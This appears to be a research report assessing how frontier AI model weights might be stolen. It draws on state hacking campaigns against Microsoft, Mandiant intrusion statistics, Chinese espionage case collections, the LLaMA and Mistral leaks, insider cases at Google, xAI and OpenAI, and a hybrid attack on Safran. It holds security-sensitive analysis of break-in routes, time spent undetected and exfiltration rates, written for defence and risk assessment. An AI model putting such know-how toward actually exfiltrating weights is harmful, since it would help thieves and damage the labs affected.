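State hackers sometimes succeed with simple methods. The SVR got into Microsoft again in late November 2023 by guessing a password. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024), which uses the company's name for the hackers, says the password belonged to an old test account that did not require a second proof of identity (multifactor authentication). The hackers then found an old test application with far-reaching access to the corporate network and used it to read employees' email. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after they got in.

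Some of the emails contained passwords and other secrets. Microsoft (2024) disclosed in March that the hackers had used these to get into some of its source code and internal systems, but it had found no sign that they had reached the systems it runs for customers. The hackers had also taken messages between Microsoft and American government agencies, which led CISA to issue an emergency order, *ED 24-02* (2024). They continued after being discovered, and in February they made up to ten times as many attempts at some kinds of attack, including password guessing, as they had in January.

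Mandiant's figures suggest that most attackers manage without a zero-day. Exploits of software flaws were the most common way in during 2025, but they accounted for only 32% of the intrusions whose starting point Mandiant could identify. The other 68% began in some other way:

| How the intrusion began | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Exploit of a software flaw | 32% |
| Deception by phone | 11% |
| Access that another group had already gained | 10% |
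| Stolen login details | 9% |
| Malicious or infected websites | 8% |
| Deceptive email | 6% |
| Malicious insider | 6% |
| Break-in at another organisation | 5% |
| Other | 13% |

The share that needed no zero-day to get in could be higher than 68%, because many exploits use flaws that the software's maker has already fixed. For example, at least four groups probably used a flaw in SAP's business software before the company fixed it in April 2025, and six more used it afterwards. The share could also be lower, because when a group took over access from someone else or came in through another organisation, that access may have been gained with an exploit. Excluding both categories gives 53%. Hackers may also have used a zero-day after getting in.

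Zero-days are still important. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days at first, or probably were. Mandiant's percentages also combine criminals with state hackers, and state hackers may rely on exploits more or less than average.

Mandiant attributes about five times as many intrusions to exploits as to malicious insiders, and most of those insiders were North Koreans who had taken remote jobs under false identities. This supports the view that hacking is the likelier route, but the true ratio may be lower than five to one, because companies hire Mandiant to investigate intrusions they don't understand. A company that catches an employee with a copied file may call a lawyer instead.

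### How long hackers go undetected

A hacker who wants a very large file needs time to find and copy it. In the best-known cases, intrusions went undiscovered for weeks to years.

| Campaign | Named attacker | Way in | Time before discovery | What the hackers took | Did they reach the most valuable asset? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, at Google | Hackers in China | Link in a message | Not disclosed | Code of the sign-in system | Partly |
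| Cloud Hopper, at Hewlett Packard | APT10 and other Chinese groups | Often deceptive emails | At least two years | Login details and clients' data | Unclear |
| SolarWinds, including Microsoft | Russia's SVR | Software update, for customers | 15 to 23 months at SolarWinds | Parts of Microsoft's source code | Not at Microsoft |
| Storm-0558, at Microsoft | Group linked to China | Unknown, perhaps an engineer's account | About a month for the emails, perhaps two years for the key | Signing key and emails | Yes |
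| Midnight Blizzard, at Microsoft | Russia's SVR | Guessed password | About seven weeks | Emails and some source code | No sign of it |
| BRICKSTORM, at various companies | Suspected Chinese group | Often impossible to establish | 393 days on average | Login details and copies of key servers | Unclear |

BRICKSTORM is a hidden program that hackers install on the systems that run a company's virtual machines. Security software often cannot run there, and the hackers also use stolen accounts to pass as ordinary administrators. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so if they discover an intruder after a year, they have no record of the break-in and may be unable to tell whether an insider helped.

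Such long stays are unusual among intrusions in general. In half of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim found out within 14 days, though this figure includes ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves when they demand payment. The median time to discovery was 122 days for espionage cases, and the same for the North Koreans employed under false identities.

If hackers had 122 days inside a lab and spent the first 60 finding the weights and getting permission to read them, they could copy a one-terabyte model in the remaining 62 days at only about 1.5 megabits a second. But half of the spies in Mandiant's cases had less than 122 days.

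### Would the same methods reach model weights?

The hackers broke into their targets in all six campaigns, but they clearly reached the most important asset in only one. This count leaves out campaigns that failed or remain secret, so it doesn't give a success rate. Still, the cases show that breaking into a company is very different from taking its best-guarded secret.

Suppose a state has an 80% chance of getting into a lab's corporate network in a year, then a 20% chance of reaching a readable copy of the weights, and then a 25% chance of getting the whole file out before anyone stops it. The chance of a theft is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 4%. If the state were certain to get in, the chance would rise only to 5%. If the two later chances were both 50%, it would rise to 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters that most of the public evidence is about break-ins, the step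 that makes the least difference to the result.

The secrets in these cases were also much smaller than a model. A signing key takes up a few kilobytes at most. If an average email is 100 kilobytes, the 60,000 from the State Department come to 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of a one-terabyte model. In its earlier campaign against technology firms and government agencies, which began in about 2006, APT10 allegedly stole "hundreds of gigabytes" from all its victims combined. APT1 took 6.5 terabytes from one organisation, but that seems to have been exceptional.

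Email and source code are also easier to reach than model weights. A company has to let its staff read email from almost anywhere, and its developers need the code on their own machines. A lab can keep its weights on far fewer systems and give nobody a reason to download them, though this is harder once a model is on public sale. Past email thefts are therefore a poor guide to the theft of an unreleased model that a lab keeps in one well-guarded place, and a somewhat better guide when the weights are spread across several cloud companies.

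Half of the campaigns in the table involve Microsoft, so their relevance to AI labs depends partly on whether the labs are better defended than Microsoft was. The board concluded that the 2023 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had stopped replacing its old consumer keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a large outage, and had no alert for keys that were too old. Other big cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, some of which they had developed after Aurora. The campaigns may therefore exaggerate what a state can do to a company that has learned from earlier attacks.

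AI labs have some advantages over Microsoft, because they are younger and have had less time to accumulate forgotten systems. Microsoft's consumer sign-in system was more than 20 years old, and the SVR got in through a test account that predated the company's current rules. Microsoft says the account would have multifactor authentication if it were set up today. But the labs have grown very quickly, and the disputed reviews of December 2026 suggest that their defences have not kept up. The Midnight Blizzard case is also a reason not to rely on a lab's published access rules, because Microsoft had good rules and the hackers found an account that those rules did not cover. It seems unlikely that the labs are now much harder to break into than Microsoft was, though they may guard their weights better than Microsoft guarded its email.

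State hackers may also be more capable than these cases suggest. The SVR didn't need a zero-day because a guessed password was enough. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox on Microsoft's service but opened relatively few, which Microsoft thinks was partly to avoid detection. It had previously used more sophisticated hidden networks, and Microsoft believes an earlier disruption forced it to switch to simpler ones. A state that wanted a frontier model badly enough could use tools that investigators have never seen.

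How much those tools would help depends on where the weights are stored. A new exploit could take a hacker from an ordinary account to a guarded server, but it would help much less against a hardware limit on outgoing data or an isolated network. The hacking record is most worrying for labs that keep their weights on ordinary connected servers, as the best public evidence suggests many still do.

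## Insiders and hackers in Chinese economic espionage cases

Frank Cilluffo, a former American homeland security official, told a hearing that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies (Defense One, 2026). China has been stealing secrets from American companies for decades, through both hackers and insiders, so its record should give some idea of how it would steal a model.

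Specialists disagree about the roles of hackers and insiders in Chinese economic espionage. CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls hacking China's preferred mode of espionage. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders the most damaging route. Both could be right, since a state might hack more often but cost its rivals more money through insiders. But the two sources also rely on case collections that count different things.

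### What the collections count

The CSIS survey lists 224 publicly reported incidents of Chinese espionage against the United States from 2000 to February 2023. It leaves out spying on American firms in China, attempts to smuggle controlled goods, and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. Hacking accounts for about 46% of the incidents. This share is approximate because CSIS counts 104 hacks and says they took place in the last ten years, but many of the hacks on its list are older.

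The other 54% includes a spy balloon, the harassment of Chinese dissidents, and at least six entries about people accused of hiding professional ties to China, so it can't be used as the insider share. CSIS also says that 10% of incidents involved non-Chinese actors, usually Americans whom Chinese officials had recruited. That figure leaves out the many insiders on the list who were Chinese citizens, so it isn't the insider share either.

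Nicholas Eftimiades, a former CIA analyst, has a larger database, which grew from about 475 cases in 2019 to 595 in 2020 and 855 by early 2025. According to 19FortyFive's *How China Spies*, a review of his monograph, the 595 cases cover ten years and come from sources including court filings, export records and foreign governments. He defines espionage broadly. In a talk reproduced in China Watch Canada's *Implications of Chinese Intellectual Property Violations on Developing Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2019), he said that it covers illegal exports and secretly acting for a foreign government, as well as stealing secrets.

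Eftimiades also said that he records whether each case involved an insider, hacking or both. In *The 5 Faces Of Chinese Espionage* (2020), he reports that the main method is to use company employees to get at restricted technology and trade secrets, but he does not give a percentage.

Eftimiades's percentages for the organisations behind the spying have changed a great deal. 19FortyFive reports that the Ministry of State Security was responsible for 16% of the 595 cases, while *Inside The Massive PRC Intelligence Machine Working On US Soil* (Cooper, 2025) reports that it was responsible for half of the 855. The 260 new cases alone can't explain this, because even if the ministry had been behind all of them, its share would have risen only to 42%. Eftimiades must have reclassified older cases or calculated the shares differently, and such choices might affect a split between insiders and hackers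 just as much.

Andrew Chongseh Kim, a lawyer and legal scholar, studied prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing trade secrets a federal crime. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim 2018) uses a random sample of 136 cases from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (Kim 2021) covers all 190 available cases from 1996 to 2020, with 276 defendants. Prosecutors accused 46% of the defendants in the 2021 study of stealing to benefit people or organisations in China, and 42% of stealing to benefit Americans. Kim's main findings concern the defendants' ethnicity and case outcomes, not how the secrets were taken.

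The economists Kao and Tadepalli (2025) combined several of these sources in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* and found 164 cases of attempted foreign espionage against American firms, 129 of which involved China. They left out thefts of customer data, such as emails and passwords, which excludes many well-known hacks. They call employees the key vector for espionage.

| Collection | Period | Size | What it includes | Insiders or hackers? |
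|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2000 to February 2023 | 224 incidents | Reported Chinese spying on the United States, and influence operations | 46% hacking; no figure for insiders |
| Eftimiades | Ten years, for the 2020 edition | 595 cases, later 855 | Chinese spying, covert agents and illegal exports | Company employees the main method; no percentage |
| Kim | 1996 to 2020 | 190 cases | Charges under the Economic Espionage Act, whoever benefited | Main findings are on ethnicity and outcomes |
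| Kao and Tadepalli | 1995 to 2024 | 164 cases | Foreign theft of company secrets, including failed attempts | Employees the "key vector"; no percentage |

### Why the answers differ

Court records overrepresent insiders because prosecutors usually want a defendant they can arrest. An engineer in California who copies files before changing jobs is much easier to prosecute than a hacker in China. Of Kim's 276 defendants, 17 (6%) were outside the reach of American courts when prosecutors charged them and had yet to face any proceedings. Hackers working for the Chinese state from inside China would normally be in this group, so they probably make up a very small part of Kim's sample.

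Reports from security companies have the opposite bias. *China's Capabilities for State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (Vanderlee, 2022) describes only hacking in its account of what Mandiant knew about Chinese spying. Mandiant mostly sees the break-ins that companies hire it to investigate. CSIS draws on both kinds of source, which may be why its split between insiders and hackers is close to even.

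Hacking's share of the CSIS list also depends on how incidents are counted. One entry covers the hacking of at least 48 chemical and defence companies, and another covers a Chinese military unit with 115 American victims. Counting each of those victims as one incident would raise hacking's share from 46% to 69%. The list also counts some events twice. Several people have one entry for their arrest or charge and another for their verdict or sentence, and the same hack of NASA's networks appears under both 2005 and 2006.

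Including smuggling would instead lower hacking's share, because shipping goods takes people. An older edition of the list, CSIS's *Survey of Chinese-linked Espionage in the United States Since 2000* (2022), excluded 50 smuggling cases. Adding 50 such cases to the current list would reduce hacking's share to 38%. Eftimiades counts illegal exports, so his database should contain relatively more cases of human spying.

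The balance between insiders and hackers may also change over time. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to restrict commercial espionage by their governments, and CSIS found a sharp dip in reported incidents that ended within a year. Eftimiades said that only hacking declined, for about seven months, and that economic espionage as a whole did not. If he is right, insiders would have made up an unusually large share of cases in 2016, even if they were no more active than before.

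INSA, an American association for the intelligence industry, argues that adversaries have turned increasingly to recruiting and placing people as American technical defences have improved over the past decade. This is plausible, and it would mean that a lab with better network security should expect more attempts at recruitment. But the claim is hard to test with these collections, because they don't give the share of each method by year, and a prosecution can come years after the theft.

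### Insiders in the semiconductor cases

The chip industry is probably the best comparison for AI labs, because a few leading firms hold very valuable secrets and China badly wants to catch up with them. Semiconductors are the most frequent target in Kao and Tadepalli's data, with ten cases, ahead of plastics with six and paints with five.

Many of these cases involve insiders. The CSIS list describes about ten thefts or attempted thefts of chip technology by individuals, most of them employees. Only one entry about hacking mentions chipmaking, and the group it describes, APT41, also targeted telecoms, healthcare and machine learning.

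An engineer who had worked at Broadcom for more than 20 years stole trade secrets about chips for large data centres before starting as a director at a Chinese chip start-up. He pleaded guilty and received eight months in prison. According to the CSIS entry for Micron, an American maker of memory chips, prosecutors accused three former employees of taking the company's designs for China's benefit.

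Chip thieves tend to be insiders partly because a rival may not be able to make a chip from documents if nobody there understands them. Production takes hundreds of steps on particular machines, and engineers leave a lot of what they learn about fixing faults unwritten. A rival that hires an engineer who brings the files also gets someone who can explain them.

Changing jobs also gives the employee a motive. Kim points out that in some economic espionage cases, an employee simply copied files they were allowed to use and took them to a new employer. Eftimiades found that thieves typically wanted business deals, cash or academic posts. Their average age seemed to be in the fifties, and he called the pattern a "retirement program", in which people near the end of their careers return to China with stolen research.

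Insiders are also easier to discover in this industry. A company knows which engineers have left for a competitor and can check what they downloaded in their last weeks. If the competitor then produces a suspiciously similar chip, the company knows whom to accuse. A hacker who copied the same designs might leave less obvious evidence. The ten or so cases therefore probably overstate insiders' share of chip theft, though this bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

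### Would the same be true of model weights?

Unlike chip designs, model weights can be used without the people who developed them, as long as the thief has the chips and skill to run the model. A hacker who steals the whole file therefore gets nearly everything an insider could have provided.

The same spy agency could sensibly recruit an engineer at a chip company and hack an AI lab. In an invented example, the agency has a 10% chance of success with an insider and a 20% chance with hackers. If chip design files alone are worth only 20% as much as the files plus the engineer, the expected value of hacking is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4% of the full value, against 10% for the insider. If the weights file alone is worth 90% of the full value, hacking yields 18% and the insider still yields 10%.

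Employees changing jobs also have less reason to steal weights than other trade secrets. An employee who leaves a chipmaker can use what they learned there without anyone noticing, and a few stolen documents might also go unnoticed. A model file is much harder to explain, and the new employer would have to use it in secret. Someone leaving for a competitor is more likely to take research ideas or code, as prosecutors say Linwei Ding did at Google.

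Access also differs. Chip engineers often work with secret documents every day, but few of the staff who change jobs each year could take a model from an AI lab that restricts copying of the weights.

Some of the chip industry's experience applies to model weights. An insider who can read the weights still has a head start over a hacker, and a foreign company can offer that person a job. The insider could also explain how to run the model efficiently or train it further, which would matter more if the lab used unusual software. But the chip cases are much better evidence about who would steal a lab's methods than about who would steal its weights.

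### The China Initiative and its critics

Some of the insider cases are weaker than they look. The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute people who stole American technology for China. Kao and Tadepalli say that it had brought more than 70 cases by 2021, and that prosecutors also used charges such as grant fraud and failure to disclose foreign ties. Kim found that most of the charges did not allege any theft or attempted theft.

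The China Initiative particularly targeted university researchers, although only 3% of the cases in Kim's larger study alleged theft from academic research institutions. Rowe, in the William & Mary Law Review, found that prosecutors had convicted almost all of the arrested professors of some crime but had not charged any of them with economic espionage. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT. A month later the Justice Department ended the initiative but kept its focus on Chinese espionage under a broader programme that does not name China.

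The problem predated the initiative. In 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the head of Temple University's physics department, for allegedly sending plans of a secret device to China. The plans were for a different device that was already public, and prosecutors dropped the case.

Kim's figures suggest that such mistakes were not rare. Among defendants with Asian names, 26% were never convicted or pleaded guilty only to false statements or similar offences, compared with 11% of those with Western names. Kim notes in an earlier study that defendants may be guilty of espionage even if prosecutors fail to convict them. Gorski and Toomey (2021), in *Commentary on Andrew Kim’s White Paper*, think the targeting was more extensive than the white paper shows, because it leaves out the many charges against people of Asian descent under other laws.

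Defenders of the prosecutions say that the Chinese government deliberately recruits people of Chinese descent, so more of them become spies. Mulvenon, in *Economic Espionage and Trade Secret Theft Cases in the US*, criticises Kim's methods and concludes that the key variable is nationality, not ethnicity. CSIS agrees about nationality, saying that Chinese citizens who plan to return to China or have close family there are easier to coerce, while Americans of Chinese descent are very unlikely to be recruited. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), the FBI's director said in January 2022 that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology.

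The defenders' argument about recruitment could explain why prosecutors charge so many people of Chinese descent, but not why so many of the charges fail. SCCEI's *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a research summary from Stanford University, reports that defendants of Chinese heritage faced more counts on average but were more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed. Kim suggests that prosecutors may sometimes charge too early because they fear the suspect will flee to China, and four cases in the first study remained open because the defendants had fled. Charging early may account for some of the gap, but prosecutors could also be quicker to read ambiguous evidence as proof of guilt when the suspect is Asian.

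Applying Kim's two rates to all the defendants with Western or Asian names suggests that prosecutors never proved a serious crime against about 18% of them. Removing those people would shrink the insider total, but a fair comparison would hold state hackers to the same standard. Most of them never face trial, so counting only convictions would remove nearly all of them from the record and make insiders look even more dominant.

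Identified spies are also very rare. The Cato Institute (2021) counted 1,485 people who spied on American soil between 1990 and 2019, for governments or companies. Only 184 of them were born in China. From that count, The National Interest calculates that a Chinese-born person in the United States had about a 1 in 404,000 chance of committing espionage each year. In the 2019 talk, Eftimiades supposed that 1% of the 363,000 Chinese students and scholars in the country might be thieves, or about 3,600 people. At the 1 in 404,000 rate, those 363,000 students and scholars would include about one identified spy a year.

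The rate of spying could be much higher among people with access to frontier models, since spy agencies have far more reason to approach them. Cato's count also leaves out unidentified spies. Even so, birthplace is a poor way to decide whom to watch. Of the 276 people in Cato's data who spied for China, 38% were born outside China, and 24% were born in the United States.

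## Thefts, leaks and attempts at AI companies

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. No lab had publicly confirmed one by 5 December 2026 either. RAND said in 2024 that one or two leading models had already leaked, but this doesn't contradict the report's finding, because the developers had already given those models' weights to people outside the company.

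### The two leaked models

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, who was probably an approved researcher or someone with whom a researcher had shared the files.

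In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company recognise its model but not recover it.

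By the two tests, the Mistral leak was an insider case, and the LLaMA leak probably was too. But both are weak evidence about closely guarded models, because so many outsiders already had the files. If a developer sends its weights to 1,000 people and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A lab that shares its weights only with a few cloud providers doesn't run that risk.

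### Engineers at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI supercomputers. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of chips train a model together. According to prosecutors, he copied the contents into new documents on his company laptop, then uploaded those documents. While still working for Google, he agreed to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

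Google noticed another upload in early December 2023. Ding said he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had appeared before investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Only then did it discover the earlier uploads, which had begun about 19 months before. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

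A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Each espionage count carries a maximum sentence of 15 years, and each theft count carries a maximum of ten.

The case is strong evidence that an employee can take secrets from a large, experienced technology company for a long time before the company notices. But the Justice Department said the stolen material came to just over 2,000 pages. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 6 megabytes of text, or less than 0.001% of a one-terabyte model. Google's failure to notice such small transfers is weak evidence about whether it would notice someone copying a model.

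In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued one of its early engineers, Xuechen Li. It alleges that he copied trade secrets about its Grok models in July, shortly before he resigned to take a job at OpenAI, and that he later admitted taking files. A federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. In February 2026 the same judge dismissed xAI's separate suit against OpenAI because the complaint described no misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

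xAI also says that Li sold about $7 million of its shares before he left. If that is true, it weakens the argument that large shareholdings keep employees honest. The employee in the earlier example, who had $10 million to lose, needed a bribe of more than $4.3 million. If that employee had already turned $7 million into cash and could keep it, about $1.3 million would be enough.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

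Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind the television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, about two days after someone put it there. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or spying for a foreign government.

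Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near the room on ten days in September. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. Prosecutors say he had also asked an internal AI tool where outside partners usually met. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) adds that he had looked up which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

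OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" at that time that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and it made the statement only four days after the arrest. Still, copying a very large file should leave more traces than making a recording, and prosecutors have since made nothing public that contradicts OpenAI's statement.

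Investigators could not recover or decrypt any files from the recorder's memory card. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, many of which might contain trade secrets. They also said they had found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. If they are right, he had probably been recording people at OpenAI for some time before anyone found a device.

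The evidence that he was working for Saudi Arabia is much weaker. Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture in the kingdom. They also say the Saudi government booked one-way flights to Riyadh for him, his wife and his son for 12 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles later offered to pay his entire bail, which the judge, Alex Tse, compared to a blank cheque. All of this is consistent with spying, but also with an engineer who was about to take a job in his home country and might have had his own reasons for wanting to know OpenAI's plans.

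Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). In requesting his release, his lawyer said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly treated their investigation as finished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

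Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October as a flight risk, but on 24 November he agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* dates the hearing 3 December. Alfozan's lawyer says Alfozan has followed all his release conditions and is not a flight risk.

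Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, this case is about ideas and plans, since a microphone cannot pick up a model's weights. Alfozan may have recorded executives because a new venture could use what they said, or he may have had no way to reach anything more valuable. The case shows how an employee's presence in the building can help with this kind of theft, since a hacker abroad could not have hidden a recorder behind a television.

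### Outsiders at OpenAI

The best-known external case is a break-in at OpenAI in early 2023. A hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work and took details of the company's designs. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The hacker also took no information about customers or partners. OpenAI told its staff and board about the break-in in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

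After the break-in, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from foreign governments. According to five people cited in AsiaOne's article, staff had raised similar concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in one place, so anyone with access could see details of many projects they did not work on. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a messaging service.

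The size and complexity of the code may once have put off some thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI says that it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the main code store does not contain the weights. In August 2026, according to one of the article's sources, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security. If these accounts are accurate, a dishonest employee or a hacker with one stolen account could have learned a great deal about OpenAI's methods without coming close to obtaining the weights.

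State hackers have also tried to break in. In 2024 a group that OpenAI suspects is based in China emailed the company's employees at their work and personal addresses. The hackers posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help and attached malware that would have let them control the recipient's computer. OpenAI said its security systems stopped the emails before they reached work inboxes.

Another attack got further in May 2026, when a supply-chain attack, the same general method as the SolarWinds campaign, reached OpenAI workers. Such an attack can work even if no employee is dishonest or careless, since installing a supplier's software is a normal part of the job. But reaching a worker is only the first step in stealing weights, and OpenAI has not confirmed that a theft followed.

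### What the cases have in common

| Case | Route | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Probably insider, through an approved researcher | Weights that Meta had shared | Copies spread online |
| Mistral's model, 2024 | Insider, at a customer | Weights that Mistral had shared | A compressed copy spread online |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023 | Insider | Chip designs and training software | Over 2,000 pages copied; convicted in 2026 |
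| Xuechen Li at xAI, 2025 | Insider (alleged) | Trade secrets about Grok | Civil suit |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, 2026 | Insider (alleged) | Private meetings | Dozens of recordings, according to prosecutors; pleaded not guilty |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | External | Research discussions | Details of designs stolen |
| Emails to OpenAI's staff, 2024 | External | Employees' computers | Blocked at work addresses |
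| Supply-chain attack on OpenAI, 2026 | External | Workers, through software they use | Reached workers; no confirmed theft of weights |

Five of the eight cases involve insiders, but that majority depends on which cases are counted. Without the two leaks of weights that the developers had handed out themselves, there are three insider cases and three outsider cases. If we also leave out the failed emails, the supply-chain attack and the two unproven allegations, only Ding and the 2023 hacker remain, and neither of them took a model. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview would add an insider case, but they could only send the model questions.

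The cases show a clearer pattern in what was targeted than in how. In both confirmed thefts of a company's own secrets, the thieves took ideas, and the two unproven insider cases also concern ideas. The only weights in the table had already left the developer's control. This fits the view that a lab's ideas are harder to protect than its weights, but it could also mean that few thieves have yet seriously tried to steal weights.

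Two leaks are far too few to show whether insiders or outsiders are more likely to steal weights. If both were equally likely, there would still be a one-in-four chance that insiders were responsible for both leaks. The sample is also skewed towards OpenAI, where half of the cases happened. Companies that attract less attention from reporters may have had similar incidents that went unreported, and even the 2023 break-in stayed out of the news for more than a year.

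The table also has no clear example of the two thieves that security specialists fear most, an insider recruited by a spy agency and a state-backed hacker who breaks in. The jury that convicted Ding believed he intended to benefit the Chinese government, but he seems to have been building his own business, and there is no public evidence that a spy agency recruited him to steal the files. The only hackers in the table with a suspected link to a state sent emails that OpenAI says it blocked.

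## Attacks that combine outsiders with insiders

A spy agency can recruit an employee of an AI lab and hack the lab's network in the same operation. No known incident at an AI company was clearly a hybrid attack of this kind, which needs both a knowing insider and technical work by outsiders. But Chinese intelligence officers used one against a French aircraft engine maker, and the United States and Israel reportedly used one against an Iranian nuclear plant.

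Insiders and outside hackers can each supply what the other lacks. An employee is already in the building, has an account and can ask a colleague for a favour, but most employees can't write malicious software or break into servers their account can't access. Hackers can do both from another country, but they can't plug a device into a computer in a locked room.

In the simplest combined attack, an insider helps hackers get in, for example by infecting a computer inside the company. The insider doesn't need access to the weights, so many more employees are worth recruiting. In the earlier example of a lab with 3,000 employees, 30 would steal the weights for the right offer, but on average only one of them could copy the file. If 1,000 employees could infect a useful computer, about ten of the 30 would be worth recruiting.

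Hackers can also help an agency find and steer a useful insider, because stolen records reveal who works where and on what. Kozy (2022), who used to work for the FBI and CrowdStrike, said in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that China's Ministry of State Security had used data from large hacks to choose later targets. His example was the theft of files from the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on American federal employees. He added that the ministry's hackers buy stolen data that could help with recruitment. Individual cases are hard to document because an employee who is approached seldom learns how the recruiter found them.

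In a third pattern, an insider carries a tool or data to or from a computer that a network attack cannot reach, such as one with no internet connection. Peter Williams carried code out of Trenchant this way, but he did not need hackers. In a hybrid attack, the insider might carry in a program that outsiders wrote.

### The aircraft engine campaign

From at least January 2010 to May 2015, officers of the Ministry of State Security in Jiangsu province directed a team of hackers against aerospace companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*. They wanted the technology of an airliner engine that the French company Safran was developing with an American partner. A Chinese state-owned company was trying to build a similar engine at the time.

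The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018), accuses two Chinese employees at Safran's office in Suzhou, Jiangsu, of helping the hackers. One, Tian Xi, was a product manager, and the other, Gu Gen, ran the office's computer systems and their security.

An intelligence officer met Tian at a restaurant in mid-November 2013. Later that month, the officer promised to bring "the horse", meaning malware, and asked Tian to take the French staff out to dinner. In December, he asked Tian three times whether the malware was in place. Tian infected a company laptop on 25 January 2014.

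About 25 days later, a company computer contacted an internet address that the hackers controlled, and American investigators alerted France. The company asked Gu to investigate, not knowing that Gu was one of the hackers' accomplices. Gu told the officer, and within hours the hackers had deleted the address.

The indictment does not name the officer, but evidence at a later trial pointed to Yanjun Xu, a deputy division director in the ministry. The laptop belonged to a French employee who often travelled to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, and Xu hoped to use it to get into the company's network in France. Tian therefore needed access only to a visitor's computer, not to the engine designs.

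A jury convicted Xu in 2021, and Davis (2024) upheld the conviction on appeal in *United States v. Xu*. President Biden freed Xu in November 2024 in exchange for three Americans held in China, as the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports. The charges against Tian, Gu and the hackers have not come to trial. None of them was in custody when Malay Mail (2021) reported Xu's conviction.

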